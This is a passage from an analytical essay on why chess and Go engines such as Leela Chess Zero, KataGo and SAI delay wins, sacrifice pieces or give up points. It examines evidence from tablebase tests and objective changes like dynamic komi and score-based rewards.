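In one game, a small version of the network played White against a human with a blitz rating of 2145. It could have forced mate in 3 with a knight check, but played a different knight check that forced mate in 5. Both moves belonged in the top bin. Ruoss and colleagues call the general problem "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory" and warn that the network may draw or even lose such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game gets longer.

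This may have hurt its results. The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that humans tend to resign when they are clearly lost, whereas many programs play on and give the network time to spoil the win. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, and that other programs may punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely. We therefore can't work out from the rating gap how many wins the network spoiled by wandering.

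To fix this, they brought Stockfish back. If the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. A later version of the paper, retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, still describes this workaround. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a critique of the study, points out that the workaround averted some draws from winning positions. That weakens the claim that the program played without search, but it supports the explanation of the wandering, because Stockfish calculates how far away mate is and the network's training data had left that out.

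### Changing the route at every move

A slow route would still win if the network followed it to the end, but the network doesn't remember a plan from one move to the next, as a human driving the enemy king to the left edge of the board would. It receives only the current position, which lists the pieces, the player to move, the special moves still available and two move counters. It has no record of its previous moves or the reasons for them.

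Suppose White can force mate in five moves on either side of the board. White makes a move that helps the attack on the left, so mate is now four moves away there but six on the right. Both attacks still have a winning chance of 100%. On the next move, a small error in the engine's ratings favours the right, and White undoes its progress. Although each move was part of a winning plan, mate is again five moves away on either side.

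A player who often makes moves that don't bring mate closer can take much longer to win. In a simple model, each move brings mate one move closer with probability p and otherwise pushes it one move further away. From a position d moves from mate, the average number of moves needed is d / (2p − 1) when p is above 1/2. For a mate in 5, a player who makes progress 80% of the time needs about 8 moves on average. At 60% the average is 25, at 55% it is 50, and at 50% it is infinite.

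A real network doesn't choose its moves at random, which can make the problem worse. If the pieces return to the same squares, only the two counters in the network's input have changed, so it may well choose the same move again. If the opponent also repeats, the position can occur three times, which allows either player to claim a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a separate rule that set a move's winning chance to 50% if it would cause a third repetition. This rule catches the last step of a loop, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

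AlphaZero had more information, because its input included recent positions and repetitions. That helps an engine avoid repeating positions, but it doesn't give it a plan. AlphaZero also searched several moves ahead, so it could find a mate and start towards it. But it chose again by the same rule on the next move, and if another winning move had more visits in the search, it could play that instead of continuing towards the mate.

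A short search may not solve the problem either, if the final evaluation doesn't account for how many moves a win will take. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess engine called SOLIS that looks up to five plies (moves by one player) ahead. SOLIS represents each position as a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. To find the direction of a White win, Hamara and colleagues took the average point for positions with a White winning chance of 1.0 and subtracted the average for positions with a chance of 0. SOLIS scores a position by how far it lies in that direction.

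SOLIS learned from positions in Ruoss and colleagues' dataset, where a mate in 1 and a mate in 20 both count as 1.0. A position can therefore score well by resembling a typical won position, even if it is no closer to mate. We expect SOLIS to make aimless moves when mate is too far away for its search to find. Its input also leaves out past positions, which Hamara and colleagues note can matter for repetitions and the limit on moves without progress. At its deepest setting, SOLIS had an estimated rating above 2500, so an engine can play strongly without learning how far away a win is.

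### Holding a win without finishing it

The critique of Ruoss and colleagues cites king and rook against a lone king as an ending where the network could switch between winning lines forever. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested other neural networks on this ending and on king and queen against king. The exact distance to mate is known in both, and with best play mate takes at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen.

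The study checked every legal position for "strict progress", meaning that the network's move brings mate closer. This is similar to p in the simple model above. The study then simulated 3,000 complete games in each ending against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. In the rook ending, 99.43% of the games finished without mate, even though the 40-move limit was more than twice what the longest win requires.

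The network was bad at forcing mate in the queen ending, though its play there looked even more like toying. In 144,508 positions and 3,000 games, it never gave an avoidable stalemate and never lost its queen unless forced to. Its main failure was reaching the move limit, three times the length of the longest necessary win, without giving mate. An engine that keeps a win safe but makes no progress may therefore be unable to finish the game.

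An engine that can finish a won game will usually do so at once when its objective gives it a reason to, as the Hex agent did when its opponent threatened to win. This suggests a way to test whether a chess engine that delays is indifferent to how soon it wins or unable to finish. A tester could give the engine the same winning position with only a few moves left before a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An indifferent engine should start making progress, provided its input includes the move count and its search reaches far enough, while an engine that can't finish should keep moving without progress until the game can be drawn.

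### When a slow win stops being certain

A player who sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to complete a quick win than a slow one, although both have counted as certain so far. If it has a 1% chance of spoiling the win on each move, its probability of winning is 0.951 from a position 5 moves from mate and 0.605 from one 50 moves away. A discount of 0.99 per move gives the same numbers.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) uses the same calculation to explain how language models play won positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Google's Gemini chose the reference first move in 45.1% of cases but won only 22.1%. Success also fell steeply as mate got further away. The study notes that the calculation is incomplete, because mistakes on different moves aren't independent and the wins were concentrated in particular positions.

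An engine that learns from its own games should learn to account for some of this risk. AlphaZero's value network learns from the results of its games, so if AlphaZero often spoils wins that are 50 moves away, the network will give those positions lower values. AlphaZero will then have a reason to prefer a quicker win, even though its training doesn't explicitly discount later wins.

This pressure should fade as the engine improves. Suppose the engine spoils a win once in 10,000 moves, and a spoiled win is a draw, which counts as 0. The quick win is then worth 0.9995 and the slow one 0.9950. With c at 2 and a policy network that favours the slow win by 0.50, the search would need about 200,000 passes to prefer the quick one. This argument is based on the training method, not on measurements, and stronger engines may have better habits that offset the effect. But the effect could explain why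 an engine can become much stronger without taking a much more direct route when it is winning.

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues has no such warning, because it learned its values from Stockfish's estimates and not from its own results. A distant mate that Stockfish has found counts as 100%, even if the network is quite likely to go wrong on the way. The network can therefore play aimless moves in positions where they put its win at risk. Its training also left out how safe a win was, which a player who enjoyed prolonging wins would want to know.

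Some long wins have more to do with the position than with the player. In the xiangqi study, the language models' successful games usually ended at about the reference length. Only 15 wins took more than four times as long, and all of them came from a single position in which the defender eventually loses for giving perpetual check, so they are weak evidence that the models like to drag out their wins.

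## Sacrificed queens and missed wins in chess endgames

In August 2018, Leela Chess Zero (Leela) twice gave away a queen in a game it was winning. This looks worse than passing over a quick mate, which only wastes time.

Leela played Chiron, a conventional chess engine, on 23 August in a test run for a computer championship on Chess.com. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, Leela played well for more than a hundred moves and could then have forced mate in 20. Instead it sacrificed its queen twice, promoted a pawn to a piece weaker than a queen, and gave away a rook and a knight. It then mated by the shortest route. In *Theory*, a Chess.com forum post, a fan called SmurfOnSteroids describes Leela promoting one pawn to a rook and then another to a knight, before promoting a last pawn to a queen. Chiron's king could apparently capture the new rook and knight, so they may be the pieces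 that Leela gave away.

In *The Day Leela Changed Computer Chess*, Danny Rensch, Chess.com's chief chess officer, called the game legendary and asked, "Can an artificial intelligence learn to troll?" The Wire wrote that Leela appeared to be mocking its opponent, but added that observers might be reading human motives into the moves.

The missed mate is easier to explain than the sacrifices. It was 39 plies away, so Leela's search may not have found it, and its objective did not reward faster wins. When several moves win, the policy network's move probabilities often decide which one is played. But a network trained on millions of games is unlikely to favour a move that lets the enemy king take its queen, so something probably made the search rate the sacrifices above ordinary moves.

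### A lookup that rewarded giving pieces away

Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* describes a likely cause in version 0.17.0, which the developers were about to enter in the championship. This version could use a tablebase only to check whether a position was won, drawn or lost, and only immediately after a capture or a pawn move. Those moves restart the count for the fifty-move rule, so the stored result is reliable. After any other move, Leela had to rely on its own network and search.

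The developers give the example of a seven-piece position in which Leela estimates its winrate at 99%. If Leela can give up material to reach a won six-piece position, that position is a certain win according to the tablebase. Leela therefore chooses the six-piece position, although it may be much harder to play.

The table below applies the same rule to a won six-piece position that the tablebase covers. The 0.99 comes from the developers' example.

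| Move | Where the winrate comes from | Winrate |
|---|---|---|
| A queen move that brings mate closer | Network | 0.99 |
| A queen sacrifice that still wins after the king captures | Tablebase | 1 |
| Promotion to a queen | Tablebase | 1 |
| Promotion to a knight that still wins | Tablebase | 1 |
| Checkmate | Rules of chess | 1 |

On the search formula's scale from −1 to +1, the sacrifice scores 0.02 higher than the quiet queen move. Suppose the policy network favours the quiet move by 0.50 and c is 2, as in the earlier examples. The sacrifice would then overtake the quiet move after about 10,000 passes, which would take two and a half seconds at the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training games.

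The lookup could also produce several giveaways in a row. After the king takes the queen, Leela again estimates quiet moves with its network, while the lookup can confirm a win after another capture or pawn move. Promotions also get an immediate lookup. If promoting to a queen, a rook or a knight would win, all three score 1, and an irrelevant factor can decide between them. This behavior should stop once the search can reach checkmate, because checkmate also scores 1. Leela's quick finish against Chiron is consistent with this.

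The developers' post doesn't mention the Chiron game, so the link between them is circumstantial, though fairly strong. The post discusses a test for the Chess.com championship that was running at the time, and Rensch says the game came from such a test. The Wire reports that Leela's programmers offered the new lookup as a possible cause. It also says the strange moves began suddenly, as we would expect if they started once few enough pieces remained for the tablebase to apply.

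Leela Chess Zero's developers write that the lookup improved play on average, but that it was "not rare" for Leela to draw or lose games it would otherwise have won or drawn. They considered asking the organisers to switch the lookup off, but thought they probably wouldn't. They had written code for a fuller lookup but hadn't tested it.

Leela was still a very strong engine. *cccc stage 2 has started and running* (Leela Chess Zero, 2018) includes a table of results from the championship's second stage that September. Version 17 had scored 60% from 15 games, level with Komodo and behind only Stockfish and Houdini.

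### Was Leela saving effort?

SmurfOnSteroids had a different explanation, based on his own habits in blitz chess. He clears the board because a bare king is easier to mate, and promotes to a rook because a queen can easily stalemate the opponent by accident. He thought Leela was doing the same to save time and energy.

The part about stalemate has some support. Without any search, the weaker of the two Leela networks that Haque and colleagues tested spoiled 0.53% of positions with king and queen against king, compared with 0.28% with king and rook. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports a larger gap, 0.96% against 0.10%, for a different Leela network on won positions in the same endings. These figures don't separate stalemates from other mistakes, such as losing the queen, but a network could plausibly learn that a rook is the safer piece.

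Search removes most of this advantage. With 400 passes per move, even the weaker network made no mistakes in either ending, so an engine searching at tournament speed would have gained little by avoiding a queen.

The claim about effort is much less convincing. Leela's objective does not reward unused time, and its network does the same amount of calculation for a crowded board as for an empty one. The developers' explanation also covers all three promotions with one rule, while this theory needs a separate reason for each. Under the theory, promoting to a rook or a knight avoids stalemate, but promoting to a queen is the least demanding choice.

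Another forum member, Teo222, said SmurfOnSteroids was anthropomorphising the program and blamed its behaviour on how the developers had added the tablebase. He predicted that the flaw could also harm its play in less obviously won positions, and the developers say it did.

### The same habit in other games

Leela continued to give pieces away in later championships. *Interesting game from CCC 5*, a computer chess forum thread, records one such game, against the engine Fire. For the last 40 moves, Fire moved only its king. Leela, playing Black, had a queen, a bishop and a pawn one step from promotion, but it shuffled the queen for at least seven moves before promoting the pawn on move 141.

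Two moves later it put one of its two queens next to the white king, which captured it. On move 156 it moved its bishop within reach of the king and soon lost the bishop too. Leela then needed 17 moves to checkmate with its remaining queen, when 10 should have been enough. The first ten were all queen moves, even though a queen cannot force mate without help from its king. Martin Sedlak, a forum member, called the game a nice win apart from the endgame and asked, "Giving up extra queen for free?"

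The faulty lookup explains this game less well. Promoting the pawn would have triggered a lookup and a certain win, so an engine that favored lookups should have promoted at once. Leela may instead have rated nearly every move at almost exactly 1. Tiny errors in its estimates could then have determined its choice of the queen shuffle, the promotion and the sacrifice.

Leela did something similar against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, in a semifinal game of the 21st Chess.com championship. *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish with BLACK* describes Leela's win, and a Lichess discussion of the finish is titled *lmao Leelas sense of humor to sacrifice 3 queens before checkmating*. Chiron, Fire and Stockfish were very different opponents, so these games don't suggest that Leela gave away pieces only against weak ones. But people noticed these three games because they were funny, and such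 a small sample can't show how the habit varies.

### Perfect play can look strange too

An engine with full access to a tablebase can also make moves that look like mockery, depending on what the tablebase stores. The simplest kind stores only the result, while others store a distance in plies. In a Master's thesis that extends the study by Haque and colleagues, Rejwana Haque defines the main distances: to mate, to the next capture or pawn move, and to the next change of material by capture or promotion.

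Suppose White has three winning moves. One starts an attack that mates in 4. Another pushes a pawn that promotes two moves later. The third captures a guarded pawn with the queen, and Black's king recaptures, but White's remaining pawns still win. The table gives invented distances for each move.

| Move | Result | Plies to mate | Plies to a capture or pawn move | Plies to a capture or promotion |
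|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mating attack | Win | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pawn push | Win | 23 | 1 | 5 |
| Queen for a pawn | Win | 39 | 1 | 1 |

A player that knows only the result has no reason to prefer any of the three. It will never spoil the win with a single move, but it could keep moving without making progress until the fifty-move rule gives Black a draw.

A player that minimizes the distance to mate chooses the attack, as most people would want. In another position, the same player might sacrifice its queen to mate one move sooner, where a human would take the simple route. A losing player that follows this measure tries to hold out as long as possible, so it may give up pieces to block the attack and delay mate by a move or two. The measure can also conflict with the fifty-move rule, because the shortest mate may need too many moves without a capture or pawn move.

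The distance to the next capture or pawn move avoids that problem, since each such move restarts the count. But it rates the pawn push and the loss of the queen equally. A player using the last measure chooses to give up the queen, and then needs another 19 moves to win a game it could have finished in 4. Each of these choices is perfect by the measure the player is using.

Leela's partial lookup in 2018 worked a little like the third measure. It steered the engine towards captures and pawn moves, but after Leela made one, the lookup gave no distance to guide the moves that followed.

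In their talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe tablebase strategy as far beyond human understanding. The best move can therefore look absurd to a grandmaster, so how a move looks is poor evidence of why an engine chose it.

Spectators also mistake drawn positions for missed wins. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, one forum member called a game between Leela and the engine Pedone "disgusting" and said that any proper modern engine would have won the ending. Another looked up the position in a tablebase and found that it was a draw.

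### How often strong engines spoil a win

Researchers at the University of Alberta have compared several engines with perfect play. In the thesis, Haque gave Leela all the positions with three pieces, those from six types of ending with four pieces, and a random 1% of the positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, leaving out any position where every move led to the same result. As before, a mistake is a move that changes the result.

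The table shows how often the stronger network made a mistake.

| Passes per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Mistakes become rarer with search and more common with extra pieces. The effect of extra pieces matters because endings in real games often have more than five. However, the five-piece figures come from a single ending, which Haque chose partly because it is difficult.

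Small error rates can add up over a long win. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 66 moves. With 400 passes, Leela made a mistake in 0.040% of the won positions. If it made mistakes at that rate on every move, independently, it would spoil about 2.6% of such wins. Without search, the rate is 1.137%, and Leela would spoil about 53% of them. These figures are rough because mistakes cluster in particular positions, and Leela chose a correct first move in the longest win at every depth of search.

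A deeper search usually helps, but one position is an exception. Leela found a winning rook move within 36 passes, then switched to a drawing king move and kept choosing drawing moves until it had made more than 80,000 passes. Its network had overrated the positions that followed the drawing moves, so until then the extra passes mostly gave the search more bad information. A tester who saw Leela keep choosing the wrong move as its search grew tenfold might easily mistake this for a preference.

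Sadmine and colleagues compared Leela with Stockfish on 17 endings, mostly without search. Across all of them, Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of won positions and Leela 1.32%. Stockfish normally depends on its search, so these rates are weak evidence of how it plays in a tournament. In the four endings where they added a search of up to 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

One result from this test looks a little like teasing. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where it was attacking the pawn, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. Going by the test's counts, Stockfish spoiled about 0.39% of the won positions where it attacked the pawn and 0.08% of the others. A human would normally take the pawn and leave the opponent with only a king.

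Sadmine and colleagues found this surprising, but they don't report which moves Stockfish played. It may have captured the pawn when it shouldn't have, since capturing the last pawn can cause stalemate. The pattern also didn't hold in most of the other endings they studied, where the pawn was under attack less often when Stockfish made a mistake than when it played correctly.

### When half a point is all there is

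Go endings don't get simpler as chess endings do, so nobody can build a tablebase for them. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a program that can solve certain Go endings exactly. The program divides the board into independent regions, works out the value of each, and combines the values to find the best move.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, was tested on 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. With its stronger network and a search of 100 visits, KataGo found a correct first move in 73.6% of the problems on average. Much deeper searches did not reliably help, and at some point its success rate began to fall.

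In one problem, only one move wins for White. After more than 200,000 visits, KataGo still ranked losing moves above it and estimated White's winrate at about 30 to 34%.

Husna and Müller also had the solver play complete games from easier positions, then had KataGo take over as White. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of these games (109 wins and 11 losses, according to the group's talk). The solver won all 120 as White.

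These results make AlphaGo's half-point wins look less like a display of control. A program that deliberately reduced its lead to half a point would need to calculate the last exchanges perfectly, and KataGo sometimes failed to do that in positions much simpler than a full game. The problems were specially constructed endings, so KataGo may fail less often in ordinary games.

The same study also found behavior closer to indifference. In 345 positions from one family of endings, KataGo's strong network always found a move that preserved the best result. But with a small search, it chose one of the theoretically strongest moves, those that improve the position most, only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and hasn't learned the small differences between winning moves. In harder positions, this kind of imprecision would lose the game.

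### Training games that stop too early

Strong engines can be clumsy in won endings, perhaps partly because they have had little practice at finishing games. Self-play training takes a lot of computing, and playing out a decided game seems wasteful, so developers often let the losing side resign.

AlphaGo Zero's developers switched resignation off in 10% of training games to check how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and they kept the rate of these wrong resignations below 5%. Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero developed, comes with a script for similar checks, *resign_analysis.py*, which sorts resignations into correct and wrong ones.

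These checks protect the accuracy of the results, but they don't replace the moves cut off by resignation. If only one game in ten continues past the resignation threshold, the network trains on about a tenth as many final positions as it would if every game were played out. It therefore gets many examples of how to reach a won position but few of how to finish the game from there.

The evidence that this causes mistakes is indirect. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by distance to mate and found that Leela's network, without search, made more mistakes at distances where the tablebase contains few positions, even close to mate, where the right move should be easy. But they counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and they leave counting the training positions to future work. Search also corrected the mistakes close to mate.

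People who worked with Leela thought that it lacked practice at endgames. Smith (2019) wrote in *"boosting" endgames in leela training?* that Leela had a problem with endgames and proposed a new kind of training game to fix it. Dietrich Kappe had trained a separate network, Ender, only on endgames. He reported in *Leela endgame training?* that its evaluations improved most when he added random values for the fifty-move count to its training positions. A network trained on few positions with a high count has little chance to learn that a won position can end in a draw under the fifty-move rule.

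By April 2020, Leela's users disagreed about whether the weakness remained. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), one user complained that Leela gave away pieces for nothing and couldn't win some won endings. Another replied that this had been true only of older networks.

Leela's record against Stockfish suggests that the problem wasn't only one of style. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* reviews a match between the two in a leading engine championship, where they played each opening twice, swapping colours. In seven of these pairs White won both games, so each engine won once with the same opening. Stockfish needed 62 moves on average and Leela needed 134. Two seasons later Stockfish won the final by eighteen wins to nine, and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that Leela couldn't convert superior positions into wins as often as Stockfish did.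 These positions were much more complicated than the Alberta endings, so Leela's difficulty may have begun well before the endgame.

### Why a habit that loses games is poor mockery

Leela's sacrifices in 2018 did not always lead to wins. Its developers say that it failed to win games it would have won without the tablebase. This suggests that Leela was not toying with its opponents, since a draw would not humiliate them.

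This argument has a weakness, because people who mock their opponents sometimes go too far and lose, and an overconfident engine might do the same. We therefore need to check the engine's estimate at the time of the move and whether it makes similar mistakes when it has no opponent to mock.

If the developers are right, Leela gave up material because it estimated that doing so made the win more certain, whereas toying would mean accepting some risk for the sake of a better show. KataGo's failure in the Go problem is even harder to describe as toying, because it rated its winning position as a probable loss, with about one chance in three of winning.

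Engines also make mistakes in drawn positions. In the five-piece ending, with 400 passes, Leela made a mistake in 0.297% of drawn positions, where a mistake loses, and in 0.040% of won ones. Drawn positions aren't always harder, since the network alone made mistakes more often in won positions in three of the six four-piece endings. But poor evaluation can explain mistakes in both kinds of position, while a wish to humiliate a beaten opponent can't explain those in drawn ones.

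The Alberta tests count a move as correct if it keeps the win, even if it doubles the distance to mate, so they measure how often engines spoil wins but not how often they delay them. Haque and colleagues suggest that future work count these delays and check how often they lead to a draw under the fifty-move rule.

A more direct test would be to give the same version of Leela the positions before each sacrifice in the Chiron game, once with the partial lookup and once without it. If the developers' explanation is right, the sacrifices should mostly disappear when the lookup is off. If Leela still gave up its queen at the same moments, something other than the lookup would be the cause.

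## What happens when the program's objective is changed

If programs waste points and moves because their objective counts every win as 1, they should stop when the objective is changed to penalize the waste. If a program continues anyway, we need another explanation.

Programmers have changed the objective in several ways, mostly to get programs that play well in handicap games or help people analyse their own games. For a long time they had little reason to fix moves that gave up points without risking the win. David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, explained why in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a forum discussion from about 2017. A program that gives up points loses the game only if it has also misjudged how many it needs, and the misjudgment was easier to correct than the waste. According to Wu, Zen and other Go programs had lost games this way. They overrated their position in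 one part of the board and, because they seemed to be winning, gave away points elsewhere that they turned out to need.

### Searching as if the game were close

An early remedy was dynamic komi, in which the program changes the komi internally before it searches, to bring its winrate closer to even. A program 10 points ahead might search as if it had to give its opponent 10 extra points. It still maximises its chance of winning, but it now has to defend every point to do so.

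Althöfer, of the University of Jena, quotes Petr Baudiš, who wrote in 2011 that Monte Carlo tree search plays unreasonably in extreme positions because of a "low signal-to-noise ratio". The signal is the difference in winrate between a good move and a bad one, and the noise is the error in the program's estimates.

The winrate formula from the section on Go shows how much dynamic komi strengthens the signal. With β at 1, falling from 10 points ahead to 6 lowers a program's winrate by only 0.0024. With an imaginary handicap of 10 points, the same loss takes its lead from 0 to −4 and its winrate from 0.50 to 0.02, a drop about 200 times as large. The better move, which needed about 170,000 passes to overtake the favoured one, would now need only a few.

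The same trick can help a program that is losing. Kierulf suggested it after AlphaGo's strange moves in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. If the program gives itself enough imaginary points to have a good chance of winning, it plays sensible moves that would win with those points. It may still lose narrowly, but it can recover if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf's program, SmartGo, uses this method, and he says, without giving counts, that it also leads to more reasonable moves in handicap games.

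Dynamic komi can also make a winning program take more risk. In the example from the section on Go, the program chooses between a 10-point lead in a messy position (winrate 0.953) and a 4-point lead in a quiet one (0.982). If it subtracts 7 points from its score, the leads become 3 and −3 points, and the calculated winrates fall to 0.71 and 0.05. The program then chooses the messy position, which raises its real chance of losing from 1.8% to 4.7%.

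Kierulf thought an imaginary handicap would not work well for AlphaGo. As he understood it, AlphaGo's value network had learned to estimate which side was better, but not by how many points, so it couldn't be used to predict how the handicap would change the winrate.

### Averaging over imagined handicaps

Morandin and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing how their program, SAI, trained. SAI sometimes returned to a position from a finished training game, changed the komi to make the position even, and played on from there. On the 9×9 board, each position had a 2% chance of being replayed this way. SAI therefore trained with many different komi and learned to estimate both the lead and β, from which it can calculate the winrate for any handicap.

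SAI uses this when it chooses a move. It takes the winrate of the current position and moves it part of the way towards 0.5. A setting called λ determines how far: 0 leaves the winrate unchanged and 1 moves it all the way. SAI then works out h, the handicap that would produce this new winrate. When it is ahead, it scores each position in its search by

value = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (lead − x))), for x from 0 to h

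Suppose SAI is 10 points ahead, with β at 1 and λ at 0.5. This λ moves its winrate from almost 1 to 0.75, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points, so h is 8.9. A move that keeps the 10-point lead has an average winrate of 0.97, and a move that cuts the lead to 6 has an average of 0.67. Their ordinary winrates differ by only 0.0024.

The average includes the real komi as well as harsher ones, so it is less extreme than dynamic komi, but it can still encourage risk. With the same range of handicaps, SAI would score the messy 10-point lead at 0.82 and the quiet 4-point lead at 0.45.

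SAI fixes the range of handicaps at the start of the search and uses the same range for every position it examines. If it chose a new range for each position, a blunder that put it behind would give it an imaginary bonus, making the blunder look less serious than it was.

In their first test, Morandin and colleagues gave 13 trained networks five positions on a small 7×7 board, each with at least two winning moves, and compared the networks' choices with λ at 0, 0.5 and 1. Only λ changed, so this is the best-controlled of the experiments. In three positions, the networks chose the highest-scoring move more often as λ rose. In the other two, they already chose it more than 90% of the time with λ at 0.

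Two of the three positions also show how a learned habit can decide between winning moves. White was winning by 4.5 points in one and by 2.5 in the other. The policy output of many networks gave weight to a cut that would lose a point, because it matched a common shape. White would have won either way, so a search that evaluated only the result had little basis for rejecting the cut. A higher λ made the lost point count against it.

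One of the positions where play didn't change is more surprising, because White won with every legal move, including passing. Only one move won by the largest margin, yet the networks nearly always chose it, even with λ at 0. They probably learned this preference in training, where they played at many different komi without receiving the komi as an input. An extra point would sometimes have decided the game, so training may have removed some slack moves before anyone changed λ.

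### How many points was SAI giving away?

Morandin and colleagues measured the effect in points on the 9×9 board, using three strong networks and switching the averaging on only when SAI's winrate was above 50%. Each network played against itself and against a weaker network, which they judged better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The table gives the results with SAI as White, and the margins cover only the games it won.

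| Averaging when ahead | Wins against itself | Margin (points) | Wins against the weaker network | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| λ = 1 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| λ = 1, without the mildest handicaps | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

With λ set to 0.5, SAI beat the weaker network just as often and by about 10 more points, so giving up those points had not made it noticeably more likely to win. Against itself, it gained almost 9 points but won 5 percentage points fewer games, so giving up some of those points had improved its chances. Hassabis's explanation for AlphaGo's narrow wins is that it gave up points to reduce risk. That would fit the games against an equal opponent better than the games against a weak one.

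Counting only won games makes the margins look slightly better than they are, because some narrow wins may have become losses and dropped out of the average. But even if each of those wins would have been by only half a point, this would explain less than 1 of the extra 9 points. Many games also ended in resignation, so the margins are SAI's own estimates. An expert player checked the estimation method on 20 games.

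Without averaging, SAI won by less against the weaker network than against itself only when it played White (7.5 points compared with 8.9). When it played Black, it won by more against the weaker network (17.4 points compared with 11.2). The smaller margin as White is therefore probably not a sign of toying with a weak opponent, since toying should not depend on the colour of the stones.

The averaging sometimes helped when SAI was far behind. In one set of games, the weaker network started with two extra stones. Without the averaging, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of these games. With λ at 0.5, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third strong network did not improve noticeably, and the results for smaller handicaps were inconsistent.

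The averaging was less useful in training. Morandin and colleagues found that high values of λ hurt SAI's performance there, so they mostly kept it at 0 or 0.1.

### Did SAI play fewer slack moves than Leela Zero?

A larger margin doesn't prove that SAI played fewer slack moves, because SAI could also have won more points by taking risks. In July 2019, Morandin and colleagues therefore asked people to look for slack moves directly. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so they chose a strong unofficial version of Leela Zero for the 9×9 board.

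Leela Zero played 200 games as White against the same weak network and won all of them. SAI, with λ at 1, had won 194 of its 200. Morandin and colleagues picked 20 of each program's wins at random, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, then independently estimated the score of each game and decided whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

No suboptimal moves were found in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. A difference this large would arise about 1.3% of the time if the two programs were equally likely to play such moves (p = 0.013). SAI also won by an average of 16.0 points, compared with 6.3 for Leela Zero.

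Leela Zero won 359 of the 400 games the two programs played against each other, so its slack moves were not a sign of weakness. A program can play more tidily and still be easier to beat.

Twenty games each is a small sample. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the same counts. If the judges had found a suboptimal move in two more of SAI's games, the original test would have given about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. The judges also counted a game with one suboptimal move the same as a game with ten.

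The judges were much weaker than the programs, so they may have marked a move as suboptimal when it gave up a point for safety, or missed one that lost a point. Morandin and colleagues report that the judges' scores differed by 1.53 points on average, but not how often the judges agreed about the moves. The 9×9 board makes counting easier, but its endgames are short, and the result may not carry over to the full board.

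The choice of games may also have favored SAI, because the sample left out its six losses, where playing for extra points would have done the most damage.

The most serious problem with this comparison is that Leela Zero and SAI are different programs with different training. SAI had learned from games at many komi, and this alone may have taught it to keep its points. The comparison shows that a program designed to take points into account played more tidily than one that wasn't, but it doesn't separate the effect of λ from the effect of training. The experiments that used the same networks do separate them, and their results agree with the comparison.

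### KataGo's bounded reward for points

KataGo keeps the reward for winning and adds a smaller one for points. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula, which can be written as

utility = w + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here w is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final margin (negative for a loss), and b is the width of the board. x₀ is the margin KataGo predicts when it starts its search. c sets the weight of the points, and Wu lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first two days of training. The arctan term levels off in both directions, so with c at 0.4 the reward for points stays between −0.4 and +0.4.

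On a full-sized board, scoring one point more than expected adds about 0.013 to the utility, and scoring four points fewer subtracts about 0.053. With a lead of 10 and β at 1, a program that considers only winning would lose 0.005 on the same scale by giving up four points. With the reward, the better move in the earlier example would overtake the favoured one after about 1,200 passes instead of 170,000. These figures treat the final margin as known, but KataGo averages over its uncertainty about the margin, which weakens the effect somewhat.

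The reward works this well only if KataGo updates x₀ before each search. If x₀ stayed at 0, a program that was 40 points ahead would be on a flat part of the arctan curve, where one more point would add only about 0.002 to the reward. It would lose little reward by giving up points, much like a program that plays only to win.

KataGo will accept some risk of losing for this reward, so the reward does more than break ties. Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points and finds a move that would gain 4 more but might lose the game by 10. By the formula, it would accept a risk of just over 2%. A discount in chess similarly encourages risk. A participant in the 2017 forum discussion proposed a stricter rule, under which a program would prefer the larger margin only when the moves' chances of winning were almost identical. Such a program would take almost no extra risk for points.

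Wu added the reward for points to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps, and he didn't count slack moves. He trained a version without KataGo's predictions of the score and of who would own each part of the board, and it learned more slowly. But those predictions are separate from the reward, so this comparison doesn't show what the reward did.

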